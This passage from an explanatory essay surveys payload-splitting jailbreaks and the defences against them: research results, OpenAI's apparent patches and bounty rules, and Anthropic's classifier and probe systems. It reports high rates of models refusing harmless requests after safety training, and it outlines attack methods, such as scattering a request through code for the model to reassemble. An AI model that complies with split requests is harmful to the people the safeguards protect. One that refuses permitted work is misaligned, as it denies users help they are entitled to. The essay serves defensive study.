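Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues studied larger changes of form in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025). They define a model as safe under such changes if a safe response to one version of a request guarantees a safe response to every version with the same meaning. They name payload splitting as an attack that works where this guarantee fails, and contrast it with competing-objectives attacks, which can change the meaning substantially.

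Their experiments spread requests over several messages or images instead of cutting up words in a single message. Splitting a request across images raised the average success rate from 16.4% to 28.4%. Splitting it across messages made less difference on average, 24.1% against 21.0%, but often changed which requests succeeded. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several messages, and 8.3% worked only in a single message.

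They also had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, rewrite each input as a plain instruction, and blocked the original if GPT-4o refused the rewritten version. This cut the success rate from 44% to 6% on the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against GPT-4o. The model could evidently read the disguised requests and had learned to refuse them, but often failed to do so until it had put them into a familiar form. Mismatched generalization predicts this result, though the test used images rather than split words.

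Unfamiliar formats can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of the harmless requests that Broomfield and colleagues presented in unusual image formats. Safety training can still affect how a model responds when a request looks strange, but it can be hard to predict whether the model will refuse too much or too little.

The two categories may also be less separate inside a model than they are in theory. For each type of jailbreak, Ball and colleagues measured the average change it made to a model's internal activity, then subtracted that change while the model processed other attacks. In two versions of Vicuna, an open chatbot, subtracting the change caused by splitting stopped all 260 attacks that had previously worked, including role play and other attacks that rely on competing objectives. Subtracting a random change of the same size left more than half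 of them working.

Ball and colleagues also found that in most of their models, successful jailbreaks weakened the internal signal that normally marks a request as harmful. A model could therefore rejoin the words correctly and still treat the request as less harmful than the plain version. But the size of the drop did not reliably match how well each jailbreak worked, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

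## How it was patched and how split requests are handled now

OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained publicly what it did about GPT-4 Simulator. The most direct evidence of a change comes from Vice, which reran Kumar's prompts a week after receiving them and got different answers. Vice concluded that OpenAI appeared to have patched the jailbreaks, but OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment.

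### Signs of a patch

One of Kumar's prompts had originally produced self-harm instructions involving pills. When Vice tried it, GPT-4 explained how to overcome an addiction to prescription pills. In another answer, GPT-4 first called atheists immoral and said it would explain why, but ended with a plea for "tolerance, understanding, and mutual respect".

Vice ran Kumar's prompts, not Albert's adaptation, and doesn't report how many times it tried each one. Chatbot answers are usually generated with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers on the same day. Chance is a less likely explanation when several answers become milder, but a few reruns can't rule it out.

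OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for March to June 2023 cover plugins, browsing, chat history and the iPhone app, but contain nothing about jailbreaks or refusals. The company had sometimes announced such changes, as in December 2022, when it told users that ChatGPT was less likely to refuse to answer questions. But according to *JailbreakRadar* (2024), safety updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 commonly came without release notes, so the lack of an entry is only weak evidence that nothing changed.

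The closest thing to an official statement may be a 2023 post by Greg Brockman, which Wei and colleagues cite as a sign that OpenAI was updating its models against jailbreaks. Brockman described GPT-4's release as a "practice run for practical AI alignment" and mentioned a maturing process for fixing issues, but he didn't name any jailbreak.

Tests of successive versions show that GPT-4 became harder to jailbreak that spring. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked 100 sensitive questions with and without AIM, the role-play prompt from Albert's site. With AIM, the March version of GPT-4 answered 78% of them and the June version 31%. Without it, the figure fell from 21% to 5%.

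Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. They also found that the June version was worse at following harmless instructions, such as rules about answer format. Jailbreaks depend on a model following instructions, so part of the improvement could be a side effect of that decline. Because AIM doesn't split words, the result is only indirect evidence about token smuggling.

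Splitting still worked on GPT-4 when Wei and colleagues tested it in late April. They probably tested the March version, because Chen and colleagues found only two major versions of GPT-4 in OpenAI's API, the interface for developers, one from March and one from June. The test may therefore not reflect changes that OpenAI had made to ChatGPT by then, so it doesn't establish that any patch was narrow.

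### What OpenAI could have changed

Suppose the umbrella shop discovers the customer's split message and wants to stop it. The shop could train the chatbot to refuse that exact message, but splitting the word in a different place might still work. It could instead train the chatbot on many words split in many ways, which should also stop messages nobody has tried yet. Or it could leave the chatbot unchanged and add a filter that blocks the message or the reply.

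Further training best explains the answers Vice received, though they don't show whether it covered only Kumar's prompts or a wider range. A filter that only blocks text would not write a new ending. Vice thought the answers had been edited, but a model writes one token at a time, so it can begin by complying and then change direction, especially if new training has made a refusal somewhat more likely.

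Clearer evidence of narrow patching comes from before GPT-4. Kang and colleagues report that after they disclosed their attacks, OpenAI blocked many of their prompts, but modified versions still worked. OpenAI could have trained on the prompts or filtered them, but either way it had not fixed the whole class of attacks.

GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern later in 2023. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tested 55 prompts from the main jailbreak communities on three versions of the model. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The November version refused even when the researchers attached the failed prompts to harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1, so it was evidently reacting to the jailbreak prompts. The researchers suspected an undisclosed safeguard. Rewording the prompts raised the average success rate to between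 27% and 39%.

OpenAI most likely changed how GPT-4 responded to some of Kumar's prompts, but there is no good evidence that it solved the general problem of split requests.

### A bounty without jailbreaks

On 11 April 2023, less than four weeks after Albert's thread, OpenAI (2023) announced that it would pay between $200 and $20,000 for reports of security flaws. The program's rules excluded jailbreaks. SC Media reported that problems with the content of prompts and answers were "strictly out of scope".

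According to the rules, which TechTarget quoted, model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often require substantial research. OpenAI asked people to report them through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. This suggests that OpenAI saw a jailbreak as material for further training, whereas a security team would usually try to fix a specific flaw.

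In *Report 8*, Albert was disappointed, because Brockman had talked about a possible bounty for red teaming. He agreed that OpenAI couldn't reward every variation of a jailbreak, but suggested paying for any it later used to test GPT-5. Whatever OpenAI had patched by then, he could still break GPT-4 easily. In the same newsletter he presented a new jailbreak that he had made in under ten minutes and called arguably the simplest yet.

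OpenAI has since begun paying for some jailbreaks. In March 2026, it launched a public bounty for safety problems that again excluded jailbreaks, but said it periodically ran private campaigns on particular kinds of harm (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened for applications in April, offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to all five of its biosafety questions without triggering moderation. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so unlike Albert, they can't publish what they find.

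### Checking the message

The shop could join any strings in a message before searching it for "umbrella", but it would have to anticipate every way of dividing or disguising the word. Joining strings indiscriminately could also create forbidden words the customer never intended.

Kang and colleagues argue that checking the input has a more basic limit. In general, the only way to find out what a sufficiently complex program will do is to run it. They connect this to the halting problem, a result in computer science that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If language models behave like programs, a filter that checks only the prompt can't always predict what the model will write.

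The mathematics proves less about chatbots than this might suggest. A chatbot's reply has a maximum length, so the shop can always run the model, wait for it to finish and read the result. A filter also doesn't have to judge every message correctly. It could block anything it can't interpret, although that would turn away some customers with harmless questions about code. Still, a filter may have to do much of the same processing as the model to work out what a user is asking for.

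Wei and colleagues make a related argument for what they call safety-capability parity, the idea that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A weaker model that can't decode Base64, for example, can't recognize a harmful request written in it. They expected the problem to grow as models gained abilities that were hard to predict. Lightweight filters can still miss text that the main model understands.

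One way to achieve parity is to have the main model interpret each message first, as Broomfield and colleagues did by having GPT-4o rewrite disguised requests in plain language. This requires an extra model run for every message, and the rewriting can go wrong.

### Checking the answer

Kang and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to output checks, because they happen after the model has run. A word search would miss the reply about shaking off the water, but a classifier that processes the sentence's meaning could still identify the subject.

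Wei and colleagues' argument still applies, because a user can ask for the answer in Base64 or another disguised form that a weak classifier may be unable to decode.

The output checks of 2023 were not very effective, even without special disguises. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's filters examined both prompts and answers, yet most of the split requests succeeded. *Do Anything Now* tested OpenAI's moderation tool on answers from GPT-3.5. The tool reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks from 68.5% to 59.4%, and that of the most effective prompt from 99.4% to 56.3%. Albert suggested that developers use a second model to catch bad prompts and answers, but he regarded such checks as "just patches" that people might eventually get around.

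Anthropic later built a much stronger version of this defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that checks the prompt and another that checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and block.

According to Anthropic, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a public challenge found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on many different requests.

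The classifiers were trained mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not necessarily stop the hate speech that Kumar obtained from GPT-4, even if they handled split words well.

### Reading both sides together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past these classifiers too, by scattering pieces of a harmful request through computer code and having the model reassemble them. (This is Jerry Wei of Anthropic, not Alexander Wei, the lead author of *Jailbroken*.) The trick is similar to GPT-4 Simulator, which appeared almost three years earlier.

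Anthropic blamed this partly on checking prompts and answers separately. A message containing "umb" and "rella" may look harmless on its own, and so may a reply about shaking off water, but the subject is much easier to recognize when the two are read together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then checks the answer against it as the model writes. They expected this to help because split requests often become easier to detect once the model starts responding.

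The exchange classifier used more compute, so the next system had two stages. A classifier that needed less compute screened every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a better classifier. The final system replaced the first-stage classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the protected model already produces as it processes text. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combined both scores.

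To compare the systems, Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked on a set of eight test questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got a system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, compared with separate classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
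|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The final system is much cheaper, and Anthropic estimates that it would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

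The evidence that the newer systems are harder to break is weaker, because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the exchange classifier were no better than the separate ones, and each discovery were independent, a result at least this favourable would occur about 25% of the time. For the final system, the probability is about 15%. The test results also cover every kind of jailbreak, so they don't show how well each system handles split requests.

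Testers found four attacks that got past the separate classifiers and produced answers to all eight questions in at least half the usual detail. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier and none on the final system in more than 1,700 hours of testing. They also found none on the two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The lack of a universal jailbreak for the final system is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove that none exists.

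How much the refusal rate fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% with the original classifiers to 0.05%. But the version of the older system that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about 32%. The final system refuses about one request in 2,000, and some of those requests may be harmful.

These results partly support the case for safety-capability parity. The exchange classifier was based on Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model than Claude Opus 4, which it protected, so a safeguard can be useful without matching the main model in every respect. Seeing both sides of the conversation can make up for some of the difference. But the older system used an even smaller model to check answers, so the improvement may have come partly from the larger classifier.

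The probe approaches parity differently, by using the main model's own processing. Kaplan and colleagues found that models can internally recognize a word from its pieces, so a probe might detect a split word that a separate classifier would miss. This may not work, because Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks often weaken a model's internal signs of harm. Cunningham and colleagues got their best results by combining the probe with a separate classifier, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

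Getting past the classifiers can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues used difficult science questions to test two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The size of the gap between the two attacks concerned them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

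OpenAI also uses a two-stage system for some dangerous subjects, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The first stage identifies exchanges on a relevant topic, such as biology, and the second examines them with a classifier that needs more compute.

### Training the model to judge the decoded request

A developer can also train the model itself to work out what a message means before deciding whether to answer. Guan and colleagues introduced one such method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes it as training models to reason about explicit safety principles before they decide. The shop's chatbot might note in its reasoning that the two variables spell "umbrella", recall that it must not discuss umbrellas, and decline.

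This approach seems well suited to split requests. The same model decodes and judges the message, so the judge can't be less capable than the model it guards. Writing the request out also puts it in a more familiar form, but the model may still answer it.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on harmful requests that they had to reconstruct from fragments. It compared a small open reasoning model with two versions given extra safety training through methods called SafePATH and STAR-1. Both versions refused every harmful request that appeared in one piece. They refused less reliably when they had to combine fragments, although the training still helped.

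The training also made the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests. On a standard set of harmless prompts, its refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePATH and 36.4% with STAR-1. These rates are not comparable with the 0.05% for Anthropic's classifiers, because the test prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones and most real traffic does not. The model was also small, and a larger one might be better at telling such prompts from harmful ones.
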